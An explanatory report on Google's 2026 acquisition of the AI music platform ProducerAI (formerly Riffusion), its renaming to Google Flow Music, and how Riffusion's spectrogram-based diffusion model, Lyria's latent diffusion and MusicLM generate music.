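# Google's acquisition of ProducerAI, the AI music platform formerly called Riffusion

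## What Google bought in February 2026

Google Flow Music is a website where people make songs by describing them to a chat assistant. In February 2026 Google acquired the platform, then called ProducerAI, along with the small startup that ran it. Seth Forsgren and Hayk Martiros had founded the startup, which was previously called Riffusion. Google announced the deal on 24 February, six days after launching its music-generation model Lyria 3. It gave the platform its current name in April, and the platform has offered a newer model, Lyria 3.5, since 29 July 2026.

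Separating the model, which turns a request into sound, from the product people use helps clarify what Google bought.

### Basic concepts

A digital recording is a list of numbers, each giving the position of the sound wave at one instant. Compact discs use 44,100 numbers a second, so a three-minute song takes nearly eight million for each stereo channel. A text-to-music model is an AI model that produces audio from a written description, such as "a slow soul ballad about moving house". Developers train it on a large collection of recordings, usually with descriptions, by repeatedly adjusting its internal settings until its output matches the description and sounds like real music.

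Many of these models are diffusion models, which generate by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. During training, developers add a known amount of noise to a real example and have the model estimate what they added. To generate a new picture or sound, the trained model estimates the noise, subtracts a little of that estimate, and repeats. The written description steers each estimate.

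Processing millions of numbers is slow and costly, so developers usually have the model work on something smaller, such as a latent, which is a compressed numerical representation of an image or a sound. One network compresses the recording, the diffusion model works on the compressed version, and another network expands the result into audio. A spectrogram is a picture of sound, with time on one axis, frequency (roughly, pitch) on the other, and loudness shown as brightness. A drum hit appears as a vertical streak and a held note as a horizontal line. Because a spectrogram is a picture, a model built for images can draw one, and software can then turn it into sound. Forsgren and Martiros's first model, from December 2022, worked this way.

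In July 2026, Google added a stem splitter to Spaces, the platform's feature for building instruments, effects and small music apps from a description, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Google’s Flow Music adds song generation, editing and stem splitting to Spaces*. Stems are the separate parts of a song, such as vocals, drums and bass, which musicians usually record separately and balance at the end. A stem splitter estimates these parts from a finished recording and separates them.

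Musicians record, edit and mix in software called a digital audio workstation, or DAW. A DAW takes time to learn, and much of ProducerAI's appeal to beginners was that they didn't need one. Android Authority's *Google Labs is making it dangerously easy* (2026) describes a user who types a request for a lo-fi beat and then changes the tempo, style or lyrics in plain words. But producers can now export what they build in Spaces as plugins, which are add-on instruments and effects that run inside a DAW, according to Synthtopia's *Google Wants You To Vibe Code Audio Plugins* (2026).

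The deal involves two parts of Google. Google DeepMind develops models, and its *Lyria 3.5* page lists Lyria alongside Gemini, a general-purpose chat model; Nano Banana, which makes images; and Veo, which makes video. Google Labs releases experimental products that use such models. MusicRadar's *Google's ProducerAI can create customized instruments and effects in your browser* called Labs an "experimental playground". Flow Music is a Labs product that uses a DeepMind model to generate sound.

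### The announcement

Elias Roman, a senior director of product management at Google Labs, announced in the Google blog post *ProducerAI* that the platform was "joining Google Labs" (Roman, 2026). Roman wrote that both teams wanted to help artists of every level make the music they imagine. Roman did not name the founders or write that Google had acquired ProducerAI. The word "acquired" appears once in the post, about Songza, Roman's music-recommendation startup, which Google bought in 2014.

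A Google spokesperson confirmed the purchase to Billboard, according to a summary by Effingham Radio, a local broadcaster. The next day, Wilson Sonsini Goodrich & Rosati, the law firm that represented Google, called the deal an acquisition in the headline of a client notice and listed eight of its lawyers who had worked on it.

It is less certain where the staff went. Roman mentioned only Labs. Music Business Worldwide's *Google acquires AI music platform*, citing a LinkedIn post by ProducerAI executive Kendall Rankin, reported that the whole team appeared to be joining Google, with some going to Labs and others to DeepMind. The two accounts are compatible, but neither Roman nor the press coverage said who went where. Because the startup had built both a product and a music model, a reasonable guess is that the product staff went to Labs and the model builders to DeepMind.

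At least two members of the team were at Google after the deal. The Neuron's podcast episode *How Google's New AI Turns Anyone Into a Music Producer* (2026) featured Rankin as a guest from Google on 29 April. A week later Forsgren (2026), the founder who had been chief executive, signed *Google Flow Music and Believe bring next-gen tools to artists* as Group Product Manager for Google Flow Music. He was therefore still running the product, or at least its product management, ten weeks after the deal.

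Roth (2026) reported in the Verge story *This Chainsmokers-approved AI music producer is joining Google* that ProducerAI would remain a standalone service. It was available in more than 250 countries and territories. Users could try it free with a limited number of credits, the platform's unit of payment. The cheapest subscription cost $8 a month for 3,000 credits, enough for around 600 songs, or a little over a cent a song. More expensive plans at $24 and $64 a month allowed more.

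### A new model under an existing product

The largest change was to the music model, which users could not see directly. ProducerAI had launched in July 2025 on the startup's own model, but by the announcement on 24 February it was using an early version of Google's Lyria 3. Among Google's other models, Gemini ran the chat, Nano Banana drew the album covers and Veo made the music videos. An agent, here a chat model that interprets the user's requests and operates the other models, let users ask for a song and then a video for it in one conversation. Google also had the platform embed SynthID, its inaudible watermark for AI-generated content, in everything it produced.

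Google seems to have bought a working product, the people who knew how to improve it, and their standing with musicians. It already had a new music model, and Roman did not mention the startup's old one. Roman wrote instead about Spaces, "creative control for artists" and the musicians who had helped shape the platform, among them the rapper Lecrae and the electronic duo The Chainsmokers, whom the startup had taken on as advisors. The startup's skill at building models may also have mattered. If Rankin's account is right and part of the team went to DeepMind, Google presumably wanted them for more than interface work.

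ProducerAI filled a gap between Google's existing music products. On 18 February, Google had added Lyria 3 to the Gemini app, where it made 30-second tracks. Google Workspace's *Create custom soundtracks with Lyria 3 in the Gemini app* (2026) suggested turning a "welcome to the team" email into a track, and Google's launch post, *A new way to express yourself*, said the goal "isn't to create a musical masterpiece". Google had also been testing Music AI Sandbox, a set of experimental tools, with professional musicians. By contrast, anyone could sign up for ProducerAI and make a whole song that they could keep revising.

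*Gemini's Music Generator*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, counts ProducerAI as another professional production tool, after Music AI Sandbox and two other projects that Google introduced in spring 2025. It treats those earlier projects as partly a response to pressure from the music industry. "Professional" is too narrow a word for ProducerAI, which has a free plan and which Roman presented as being for aspiring musicians as well as established ones. Still, the article shows that Google had been working on tools for musicians for almost a year before it bought one.

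Forsgren emphasized Google's resources, telling the Verge that the team was "just scratching the surface" of what the models could do with everything Google had to offer. Training a music model takes expensive computing, which the startup no longer had to pay for itself under Google. That would appeal to a company whose one reported funding round had raised $4 million.

### What Google did not disclose

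Google did not disclose the financial terms, according to Effingham Radio's summary of the Billboard report, and no reliable outlet appears to have published a price in the nine months since. The $4 million that the startup raised in October 2023 is a poor guide to the price, because it is the amount investors put in more than two years earlier, before ProducerAI existed.

The structure of the deal is also unknown. WSGR did not specify whether Google bought the whole company or bought selected assets, such as the software and the brand, and hired the staff separately. The difference could matter because the startup had trained its own music model. A buyer of the whole company normally takes on any legal claims over that training, while a buyer of assets can often avoid them. WSGR's description does make it unlikely that the deal resembled the one Google had recently reached with Hume AI,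 a voice startup, in which Google brought in the chief executive and top engineers through a licensing deal, as Music Business Worldwide noted.

The only known figure for the size of the team is 13 people, which Wieduwilt gave without a source in the newsletter article *Producer.AI just became a Google Labs product*. That is plausible for a company with $4 million in known funding, but neither Google nor any of the larger outlets has confirmed it. Roman gave no figures for users, subscribers or revenue either, so outsiders can't work out how large a business Google acquired.

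Google also did not announce when the parties signed or completed the deal. WSGR gave a date only for the announcement. ProducerAI was already using Lyria 3 by then, so the technical work must have started earlier, quite possibly before the model's public launch on 18 February.

### From the deal to December 2026

The platform has changed in several ways since Roman described it in February. In March, Google replaced the preview model with Lyria 3 Pro, which can make tracks up to three minutes long and lets users ask for specific parts of a song, such as a bridge, according to the company's *Lyria 3 Pro* announcement. In April, Google renamed the platform Google Flow Music, to match Flow, the Labs video tool. In *Google renames brand-new ProducerAI music editor to ‘Google Flow Music’*, 9to5Google interpreted the change as making the two tools a product family.

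The platform's place in Google's release schedule has also changed. Lyria 3 appeared first in the Gemini app, and ProducerAI's use of it became public six days later. Google reversed the order with Lyria 3.5, which it launched in Flow Music on 29 July, promising better lyrics, more expressive vocals and easier control of tempo and length (Google, 2026). The model reached Gemini users at about the start of September, according to *Google brings its Lyria 3.5 music model to every Gemini user* (Constantin, 2026). One release is weak evidence of a policy, but it suggests that Google had come to treat the acquired platform as a main outlet for its music models.

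### Timeline

- **December 2022:** Forsgren and Martiros's open-source music model, Riffusion, goes viral.
- **July 2025:** Their startup launches ProducerAI, using its own music model.
- **18 February 2026:** Google launches Lyria 3 in the Gemini app.
- **24 February 2026:** Google announces that ProducerAI is joining Google Labs.
- **March 2026:** Google brings Lyria 3 Pro to ProducerAI; independent musicians sue Google over the training of Lyria 3.
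- **17 April 2026:** ProducerAI becomes Google Flow Music, going by the date on the platform's own post, which King of Computer Media's *Google Names Its Music Expansion ‘Google Flow Music’* (2026) reproduces.
- **29 July 2026:** Google launches Lyria 3.5 in Flow Music.
- **October 2026:** Google lets users export Spaces as plugins for a DAW.
- **19 November 2026:** Google publishes work by artists from its latest residency programs, presented by Doyle (2026), in *See some of the work from Google Flow and Flow Music Sessions*.

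## How Riffusion began and how its first model worked

The entrepreneur Seth Forsgren and the engineer Hayk Martiros released Riffusion in December 2022 as a hobby project. Stable Diffusion, an open-source AI model that makes pictures from written descriptions, had come out that summer, and the two wondered whether it could draw pictures of sound. In a LinkedIn post quoted in *Riffusion AI Visualizes Music From Text Prompts* (2023), Martiros wrote that other methods for making audio from text already existed, but "none as simple or general" as adapting the image model.

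Forsgren and Martiros adapted Stable Diffusion by fine-tuning it, which means continuing to train a finished model on a smaller set of new examples. They wrote on the project's explanatory page, *Riffusion*, that they used version 1.5 "with no modifications" to its design. The model itself never handled audio. Separate software turned recordings into spectrograms before training and turned the model's new spectrograms into sound afterwards.

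### Turning recordings into pictures

The software makes a spectrogram with the short-time Fourier transform, or STFT. It cuts the recording into short, overlapping stretches and measures how much of each frequency each stretch contains. If $x[n]$ is the $n$th number in the recording, the result for stretch $m$ and frequency $k$ is

$$X[m,k] = \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} w[n]\,x[n+mH]\,e^{-2\pi i kn/N}$$

$N$ is the length of a stretch, $H$ is the distance between the starts of consecutive stretches, and $w[n]$ is a window, a curve that fades each stretch in and out. The exponential is a compact way of writing a cosine wave and a sine wave at frequency $k$. Multiplying the recording by these waves and adding up the products gives a large result if the recording contains that frequency and a small one if it doesn't.

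Each result is a complex number, which has a size and an angle:

$$X[m,k] = |X[m,k]|\,e^{i\varphi[m,k]}$$

The size $|X|$, or magnitude, gives the strength of the frequency. The angle $\varphi$, or phase, gives the wave's position in its cycle at the start of the stretch. A spectrogram picture records only the magnitudes, with one column for each stretch and one row for each frequency.

According to the release notes for version 0.3, Riffusion sampled audio 44,100 times a second and analyzed it in windows 100 milliseconds long. A new window started every 10 milliseconds, so neighboring columns of the picture shared nine-tenths of their audio. The software padded each window with silence to 400 milliseconds, which yields 8,821 frequencies spaced 2.5 hertz apart. That is too many rows for the picture, so the software merged those below 10,000 hertz into 512 bands spaced on the mel scale, where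 equal steps sound like equal steps in pitch. By the standard formula, the bands are about 4 hertz apart at the bottom of the picture and nearly 60 at the top.

Loud sounds can be many thousands of times stronger than quiet ones, but a grayscale image has only 256 shades. The software stored the fourth root of each magnitude to compress the range. It also inverted the shades, so darker means louder in Riffusion's images, unlike in most spectrograms.

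Forsgren and Martiros paired each picture with a text description of the clip. They did not publish the list of recordings. In their model card, the notes that accompany the downloadable model, they recommend an audio collection from LAION, a nonprofit that compiles training data, but don't say whether they used it. As of early 2024 they had released no official report on the training or its results, according to *Workflow-Based Evaluation of Music Generation Systems* (2025). So outsiders don't know how many recordings were used to train the model or who owned them.

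### Fine-tuning Stable Diffusion

Stable Diffusion works on latents. Its first network compresses a color picture of 512 by 512 pixels, which takes 786,432 numbers, into a grid of 64 by 64 points with four numbers at each, or 16,384 in all. Call this latent $z_0$. For each training example, the software picks a noise level $t$ between 1 and 1,000 and mixes the latent with random noise $\varepsilon$:

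$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 at the lowest noise level to almost 0 at the highest, so $z_t$ ranges from a nearly clean picture to nearly pure noise. The square roots keep the overall strength of the mixture about the same at every noise level.

A second network, written $\varepsilon_\theta$, receives the noisy latent, the noise level and a numerical version $c$ of the description. It estimates the noise. Training adjusts the network's internal settings $\theta$ to reduce the average squared error of that estimate:

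$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)\rVert^2\,\right]$$

This formula applies to both photographs and spectrograms. The network can estimate noise well only if its settings capture what dogs look like, for a picture of a dog, or the low, evenly spaced marks that a bassline leaves, for a spectrogram labeled "funk bassline". Forsgren and Martiros could therefore keep the objective and the network as they were and change only the examples.

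Once trained, the network can run the process in reverse. Rearranging the noising equation turns an estimate of the noise into an estimate of the clean latent:

$$\hat z_0 = \frac{z_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\varepsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

The first estimate, made from pure noise, is a vague average of everything that fits the description. The software moves only part of the way towards it, to a slightly lower noise level, and estimates again.

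Another network, CLIP, produces $c$ from the description. Forsgren and Martiros left CLIP unchanged and found that many words missing from their own captions still worked, because CLIP gives words of similar meaning similar numbers. They also credited Stable Diffusion's original training, on LAION's collection of captioned images, with an understanding of "musical concepts". That is probably true only in a limited sense. In a photo collection, the word "saxophone" goes with pictures of the instrument, which look nothing like the spectrogram of its sound, so the fine-tuning had to teach the link between the word and the spectrogram. More likely, the model kept CLIP's grouping of "saxophone" with "trumpet" and "jazz", along with Stable Diffusion's general ability to draw clean lines and textures.

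The finished model consists of the networks' settings. It has no index of stored spectrograms and does not look up any recording when it generates a clip. Synthtopia's *New Project, Riffusion, Applies AI Image Generation Technology To Music* wrongly described the software as comparing random noise with such an index and picking the closest match.

### Recovering the missing phase

Software can recover the original recording from a complete STFT, but Riffusion's pictures contain no phases, and magnitudes alone do not determine a sound. For example, flipping a recording's waveform upside down shifts every phase by half a cycle without changing any magnitude. That shift is inaudible, but other phase errors are easy to hear because they make waves from overlapping stretches partly cancel each other.

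Forsgren and Martiros left phase out because it is "chaotic and hard to learn". A steady tone is a plain horizontal line in the magnitude picture, but a tiny change in its pitch gives a completely different pattern of phases. The picture's columns are 10 milliseconds apart, so a tone of 440 hertz completes 4.4 cycles between one column and the next, and its phase jumps by four-tenths of a cycle each time. At 450 hertz, the jump is half a cycle.

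The phases can be estimated because the stretches overlap. With 100-millisecond windows starting every 10 milliseconds, each instant of sound falls within ten columns, and all ten must match the same sound at that instant. Most arbitrary combinations of magnitudes and phases don't meet this condition, so they aren't the STFT of any recording. *From Spikes to Speech* (2025) explains that this shared information lets an algorithm infer the phases from the structure of the magnitudes.

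Riffusion used the Griffin-Lim algorithm, which dates from 1984. If $A[m,k]$ stands for the magnitudes in the picture, the aim is to find a waveform whose own magnitudes are as close to them as possible:

$$\min_x \sum_{m,k}\bigl(|X[m,k]| - A[m,k]\bigr)^2$$

The algorithm assigns random phases to the picture's magnitudes, and then repeats two steps. First it converts the result into a waveform, blending the overlapping stretches, and takes the STFT of that waveform. The columns now agree with each other, because they come from one actual sound, but the blending has changed the magnitudes. So the algorithm keeps the new phases, puts the picture's magnitudes back, and starts again. *Deep Griffin-Lim Iteration* (2019) writes one round as

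$$X^{(j+1)} = P_C\bigl(P_A(X^{(j)})\bigr)$$

where $P_A(X) = A \cdot X/|X|$ restores the magnitudes and $P_C(X)$ goes to the waveform and back.

The error falls with each round until it levels off, but the result may still be wrong. *Estimating a Signal from a Magnitude Spectrogram via Convex Optimization* (2012) found that the algorithm often failed to recover a signal from its true magnitudes, even after several different random starts. Riffusion's task was harder because its magnitudes came from a network, and perhaps no sound has exactly those magnitudes. *Generative adversarial network-based approach to signal reconstruction from magnitude spectrograms* (2018) gives artificially created spectrograms as an example where more rounds may never produce high-quality audio. In speech, the typical faults are extra reverberation and "phasiness", a smeared, hollow quality, according to *Phase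 reconstruction from amplitude spectrograms based on von-Mises-distribution deep neural network* (2018).

### One clip from start to finish

One of Forsgren and Martiros's examples was "funk bassline with a jazzy saxophone solo". A tutorial from OpenVINO, Intel's toolkit for running AI models, includes code for the whole process, which would handle that prompt as follows:

1. CLIP turns the prompt into numbers, and the software fills a latent grid of 64 by 64 points with random noise.
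2. The noise-estimating network and the software remove the noise in stages. The default is 50 steps, though the tutorial's own example uses 20.
3. Stable Diffusion's last network expands the latent into a picture of 512 by 512 pixels.
4. The software reverses the shades and raises each value to the fourth power to get magnitudes. A pixel halfway between white and black stands for one-sixteenth of the maximum.
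5. It spreads the 512 mel bands back over the 8,821 evenly spaced frequencies. This can only be approximate, because each band near the top merged many frequencies into one number.
6. The Griffin-Lim algorithm runs for 32 rounds and produces a waveform.

The picture has 512 columns spaced 10 milliseconds apart, so the clip lasts 5.12 seconds, which Forsgren and Martiros rounded to five. At 44,100 samples a second, the clip contains about 226,000 samples, all derived from a latent of 16,384 numbers.

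Forsgren and Martiros wanted music to play continuously while users typed, so the app had to finish each clip before the previous one ended. They rented data-center graphics chips for the public website and told people who wanted to run the app at home that they needed a chip that could produce a Stable Diffusion image in under five seconds.

### Joining clips into longer music

Playing clips one after another did not work, even when they came from the same prompt. Each had its own key and tempo, and its first beat fell in a different place.

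Forsgren and Martiros's solution was image-to-image generation, a technique that Stable Diffusion already supported. The software starts from an existing spectrogram, called the seed image, instead of pure noise. It compresses the seed image into a latent, uses the noising equation to add some noise, and then removes the noise under the guidance of a new prompt. A setting called denoising strength controls how much noise is added. At 0, the seed image comes back unchanged, and at 1 almost nothing of it remains.

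Riffusion's default denoising strength was 0.75. With Stable Diffusion's usual noise schedule, that reduces the seed latent to roughly a quarter of its original strength and adds noise about four times stronger than what remains. Fine detail disappears, but the broad layout, including where the beats fall, can still come through. Forsgren and Martiros reported that 0.75 kept most prompts on the beat and that higher settings could quickly become chaotic. They also used the technique to change a clip's instruments while keeping its structure, turning a rock guitar solo into a folk fiddle solo.

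They made each seed image an exact number of measures long, so that the end of a clip led back into its beginning. For example, two measures of four beats fill 5.12 seconds at about 94 beats a minute.

Clips with a shared beat could still differ abruptly in melody and mood. To smooth the change, the software generated intermediate clips by interpolation, which means taking points on a path between two endpoints. Between two prompts $a$ and $b$, it blends their numerical versions:

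$$c_s = (1-s)\,c_a + s\,c_b$$

As $s$ rises from 0 to 1, the description shifts gradually from one to the other. For a single prompt, the software instead blends two different sets of starting noise. A plain average won't do here, because averaging two independent sets of noise leaves only about 71% of the strength that the network has been trained to expect. Software for this purpose normally follows an arc instead, approximately

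$$\varepsilon_s = \cos\!\left(\tfrac{\pi s}{2}\right)\varepsilon_a + \sin\!\left(\tfrac{\pi s}{2}\right)\varepsilon_b$$

The model then generated each intermediate clip in full. Halfway between typing noises and jazz, it produced a new piece of audio that fitted a description somewhere between the two, whereas a DJ's crossfade would play both recordings at once. Forsgren and Martiros published a 20-step transition from typing to jazz. The recordings they posted with it last 1 minute and 42 seconds, which matches the total length of 20 clips of 5.12 seconds.

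They also wrote, too generously, that every point in the latent space "decodes to a viable output". Stable Diffusion produces an image for any latent, but the image may not convert to good music. They warned in their own prompt guide that a genre much faster than the seed image would give "poor, generic audio".

The Decoder reported that visitors could use the public website without registering and could choose among five seed images and four levels of denoising. If a visitor typed a new prompt, the music gradually shifted towards it. Otherwise, the music moved between variations of the previous prompt.

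### Where the method broke down

The most obvious weakness was the sound, which Synthtopia called "lofi" and blamed on the resolution of the spectrograms. Resolution was certainly part of the problem, but a sharper picture would not have fixed all of it. The pictures stopped at 10,000 hertz, about half the range of human hearing, which removes much of the brightness of cymbals and the breath in a voice. Each 100-millisecond window spread a drum hit over about ten columns of the picture. Stable Diffusion's compression then represented each block of eight by eight pixels, or 80 milliseconds of sound, with just four numbers. Small errors in the picture also grew when the software converted it back to audio, because it raised every shade to the fourth power, turning a 5% error in a shade into an error of about 22% in the magnitude. Finally, the Griffin-Lim algorithm added its own flaws.

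Song structure was a deeper problem. Interpolation made each clip resemble its neighbors, but no part of the system represented a verse or a chorus, or could bring back a melody from a minute earlier. Within the project's first weeks, Synthtopia wrote that the process "does not account for form" and doubted that it would produce anything conventionally musical in the near future. That was a fair judgment of Riffusion's first model, and more training data alone would not have solved the problem, because the model handled only five seconds at a time.

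Users also couldn't write lyrics. The prompt described a style, and the model couldn't assign words to particular moments. Prompts such as "jamaican rap" produced voice-like sounds but no intelligible words. One Synthtopia reader, who had edited a Riffusion track and liked the result, named its language "Garblefarkle". Clear speech would have been difficult even if the training captions had included lyrics, because many consonants last only a few hundredths of a second, which is shorter than a single window.

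Listeners nevertheless liked the model more than its technical faults would suggest. For *Benchmarking Music Generation Models and Metrics via Human Preference Studies*, Grötschla, Solak and colleagues (2025) generated 6,000 clips with 12 models and had more than 2,500 people compare them in pairs. Riffusion came seventh in listener preference. It was effectively tied with two versions of MusicGen, which Meta released six months later, and clearly ahead of three other research models. Version 3.5 of Suno, a commercial song generator, came first, and the researchers' strength scores imply that listeners would prefer it to Riffusion about 80% of the time.

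Riffusion ranked last on four of the study's five automatic measures of music quality, which compare the statistics of a set of generated clips with those of real music. This may be because the measures penalize missing high frequencies and phase errors more than people do. But the study also suited Riffusion, because its ten-second instrumental clips hid the lack of song structure and lyrics. Seventh place is therefore good evidence that the model could produce a pleasant loop, but little evidence of how well it could produce songs.

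Researchers have used the model as a point of comparison almost since its release. *Noise2Music* (2023) compared Google's own music generator with Riffusion, using the Riffusion code from 24 December 2022, nine days after Riffusion appeared. Google's researchers cautioned that the comparison might favor their system, because its training data may have been closer to the test music. *MUSEBENCH* (2026), a test of software for detecting AI-generated music, still included Riffusion among its ten generators in October 2026.

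### From hobby project to ProducerAI

Forsgren and Martiros had released both the code and the trained model, so other people could run and alter them. The copy on Replicate, a service that hosts AI models, has run 1.1 million times. Some users fine-tuned the model further on a single band's music. The Decoder wrote that the output of a version trained on the German metal band Rammstein had modest sound quality but a recognizable style.

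The pair formed a company, also called Riffusion, and raised a $4 million seed round in October 2023. Greycroft led the round, and Music Business Worldwide names South Park Commons and Sky9 as the other participants. Sources disagree about whether The Chainsmokers invested. *Generative AI Music Startup Riffusion Raises $4M* (2023) calls them investors as well as advisers, while Music Business Worldwide lists them only as advisers. The second account is safer because it separates the investors from the advisers. Alex Pall, one half of the duo, may have taken a formal advisory role later, since VentureBeat wrote in January 2025 that he had "recently joined" the company's advisory board.

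The company relaunched its website in the same month as the funding, and the new version could generate vocals. Users typed or spoke lyrics, described a sound and received short songs called riffs. They had already made more than 500,000 of them. According to AudioCipher's *Riffusion's Text-to-Song Generator*, the app first generated an instrumental track and then added matching vocals, and it could split the result into stems. AudioCipher sells its own music tool and did not explain how it knew about the two stages, so that detail is uncertain.

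In 2022, Riffusion's prompt guide encouraged people to "try your favorite artists", but by the time of the funding, the startup was emphasizing that its model made original riffs and did not imitate famous musicians.

On 30 January 2025, Riffusion launched a free service that made complete songs with a new model called Fuzz. VentureBeat's *Riffusion's free AI music platform could be the Spotify of the future* reported that Fuzz accepted text, audio or images as prompts and adapted to each user's taste over time. The company then had 10 people, which makes the later figure of 13 at the sale more plausible. Messina's *Riffusion*, a listing on the product-launch site Product Hunt, gave the model's full name as FUZZ 0.8. In the comments, a Riffusion employee said that musicians had been testing it privately and that the service included a lyrics generator called Ghostwriter.

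Early reactions were good. BGR's *I found a free AI music generator* (2025) described the output in its headline as something that "legitimately sounds like real, professional music", and its reviewer was used to such models producing samples that were too short. VentureBeat wrote that Fuzz had beaten competing models in blind listening tests that used the same lyrics and prompts. The claim is hard to assess because VentureBeat didn't give the competitors' names, the number of listeners or any scores.

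Researchers had already published diffusion models for speech in 2020. Riffusion's contribution was to show that an unmodified image model could generate audio. VentureBeat went further, crediting Riffusion with the original insight of using diffusion models for audio, and said Google, Meta and TikTok were building on it.

The company did not publish a technical description of any Fuzz model, and the models' architecture, size and training data remain unknown. VentureBeat wrote that the technology "builds upon" the spectrogram work, which could mean that Fuzz still generated spectrograms or only that the same people built it. A full song with intelligible lyrics requires at least a way to structure music over several minutes and align the words with it. The 2022 design lacked this, so Fuzz must have differed from it substantially.

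FUZZ-1.0 followed, which let users swap individual stems in a track, and the company began selling memberships from $8 a month. In July 2025 it launched ProducerAI as the successor to the Riffusion site, at first by invitation only. Wieduwilt's *I tested the new Producer.ai AI song generator* lists three models: FUZZ-2.0, a looser variant called FUZZ-2.0 Raw, and a simpler one called Classic. Users now made requests in a chat and could also set sliders for how closely the model followed the prompt and how strange the music should be.

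Wieduwilt liked the chat but was less impressed by the music. Drums and orchestral instruments sounded artificial to the reviewer, rock and metal were unconvincing, and audio quality was behind that of Suno and Udio, another song generator. Experimental and ambient music came out better. This was one reviewer judging a handful of songs shortly after launch, but the assessment is hard to reconcile with the blind test results the company had reported six months before for an earlier FUZZ model.

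The last known version was FUZZ-2.0 Pro. MusicAPI, a company that resold access to the model, announced it on 18 October 2025 in a changelog titled *Webhook Support & FUZZ-2.0 Pro* and described its audio quality as comparable to version 5 of Suno. MusicAPI stood to gain from the comparison and published no test to support it. Four months after the announcement, ProducerAI was running on Lyria 3.

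## How Lyria generates a song

Unlike the startup's FUZZ models, Lyria has a short public technical description. Google DeepMind's model card, *Lyria 3* (2026), describes the design in one sentence, which states that the model uses "latent diffusion, applied to temporal audio latents". Lyria therefore belongs to the same broad family as Riffusion's first model, which also started from a noisy latent and removed the noise in steps. The main difference is that Lyria's latents represent compressed audio rather than compressed pictures of sound.

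According to the card, it applies to Lyria 3 "and subsequent versions", which would include Lyria 3.5. But DeepMind last updated the card in March 2026, four months before launching Lyria 3.5, so the design could have changed since.

### Why the sound needs compressing

A three-minute stereo song contains about 15.9 million samples. A diffusion model working on the raw recording would have to estimate the noise in all of them at every step.

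Relating distant parts of the song to each other would be harder still. A chorus should return in recognizable form after a minute, so the network must connect the two moments. Many music models do this with a transformer, a type of network that compares every position in a sequence with every other, so the computation grows with the square of the sequence's length. Three minutes contain 7.9 million instants, so a transformer would have to compare about 63 trillion pairs.

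An encoder, a network that compresses the recording, makes the sequence much shorter. Google has not published the dimensions of Lyria's latents, but the encoder of Magenta RealTime, another DeepMind music model, divides each second into 25 frames. At that rate, a three-minute song has 4,500 positions and about 20 million pairs of positions, some three million times fewer pairs than in the uncompressed recording. If each frame held 64 numbers, a plausible size for a music model, the song would take 288,000 numbers, about 1/55 as many as the uncompressed recording.

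"Temporal" presumably means that Lyria's latents form a sequence in time, each covering every frequency in a short stretch of sound. Riffusion's latent was a square grid, with frequency on one axis and 5.12 seconds of time on the other, because Stable Diffusion was designed for square images. A sequence is easier to lengthen, which would have helped DeepMind extend its tracks from 30 seconds to three minutes within weeks.

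### From the prompt to the waveform

The encoder does most of its work during training, when it compresses the example recordings. To make a song from text alone, the system needs no recording to compress. It probably goes through these steps:

1. A language model reads the prompt, plans the song and writes any lyrics that the user hasn't supplied. Google states part of this in its guide for developers, Google's *Generate music with Lyria 3.5*: the model works out the intro, verses and choruses before it generates audio, and it returns lyrics or a description of the structure along with the song. That a language model does the planning is an inference, but a strong one, since an audio diffusion model has no obvious way to write text.
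2. A text encoder turns the description and the lyrics into numbers that can steer the diffusion model. Google has not described this step. Some version of it is necessary in any model that follows written prompts.
3. The system fills a latent with random noise, and the diffusion model removes the noise in stages. Google's phrase "latent diffusion" covers this step in outline, but Google has not given the number of stages or the kind of network.
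4. A decoder expands the clean latent into a stereo waveform. The word "latent" implies a decoder, though Google has not described that either.
5. Google adds its SynthID watermark, as it states in both the card and the guide. It has not published where in the process this happens.

The developer documentation offers some further support for the first step. Google DeepMind lists an input limit of 131,072 tokens, the word fragments in which language models read text. That limit is normal for a chat model but far more than a description of a song needs. The same page lists "thinking", a setting for step-by-step reasoning, as unsupported, so developers apparently can't adjust the planning, even though it takes place.

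Most models of this kind use classifier-free guidance to strengthen the prompt's influence. At each stage, the network makes one estimate with the prompt and another without it. The software multiplies the difference between the two and adds the result to the estimate made without the prompt. A larger multiplier makes the music follow the prompt more closely but reduces variety. DeepMind used this technique in Magenta RealTime, with a multiplier of 5, so Lyria probably uses it too.

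The decoder removes the need for Riffusion's most awkward step, which was using the Griffin-Lim algorithm to guess the phases missing from its pictures. Developers normally train an audio encoder and decoder together, adjusting both until the decoder's output sounds like the original recording. The latent can then carry whatever phase information the decoder needs. Compression still loses some detail, but the decoder has learned from recordings how to fill it in plausibly.

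DeepMind trained the networks on audio with text captions "at different levels of detail", which may explain why the model accepts both a vague request for a birthday tune and a paragraph of musical instructions. The card names three training phases. The first, conditional pre-training, presumably taught the model to generate audio that fits a caption. The second, supervised fine-tuning, normally uses a smaller set of chosen examples. In the last, reinforcement learning from human and critic feedback, people and probably a scoring model rated the output, and DeepMind adjusted Lyria to make highly rated output more likely. The card lists these phases under safety measures, so the raters may have judged safety as well as musical quality.

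### MusicLM, Google's earlier design

Google had previously generated music much as a chat model generates text. *MusicLM* (Agostinelli, Denk and colleagues, 2023) describes turning recordings into tokens, here whole numbers from a fixed list, and training transformers to predict each token from the ones before it. The paper came out the month after Riffusion.

MusicLM's encoder, SoundStream, divided each second of mono sound into 50 frames and described every frame with 12 tokens. The first token picked out whichever of 1,024 stored patterns was closest to the frame. The second picked a pattern to match the remaining error, and so on:

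$$v \approx e_1[k_1] + e_2[k_2] + \dots + e_{12}[k_{12}]$$

Here $v$ is the frame in numerical form, $k_q$ is the token at level $q$, and $e_q[k_q]$ is the stored pattern that the token selects. The early levels capture the broad sound and the later ones add detail. This method, called residual vector quantization, needs only 12,288 stored patterns to produce $2^{120}$ combinations.

Even so, a three-minute song takes 108,000 of these tokens. Agostinelli and colleagues split the work into stages to make it manageable. One transformer first predicted 25 "semantic" tokens for each second of music to represent its longer-term structure. Later stages predicted the sound itself, starting with the first four levels of each frame and finishing with the other eight.

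Captioned music was scarce, so the researchers used MuLan, a network that gives a piece of music and a description of it similar numbers. During training, MusicLM received MuLan's numbers for each recording. When someone typed a prompt, it received the numbers for the text instead. Google could therefore train the model on 280,000 hours of music without captioning it, whereas DeepMind did caption the recordings for Lyria 3.

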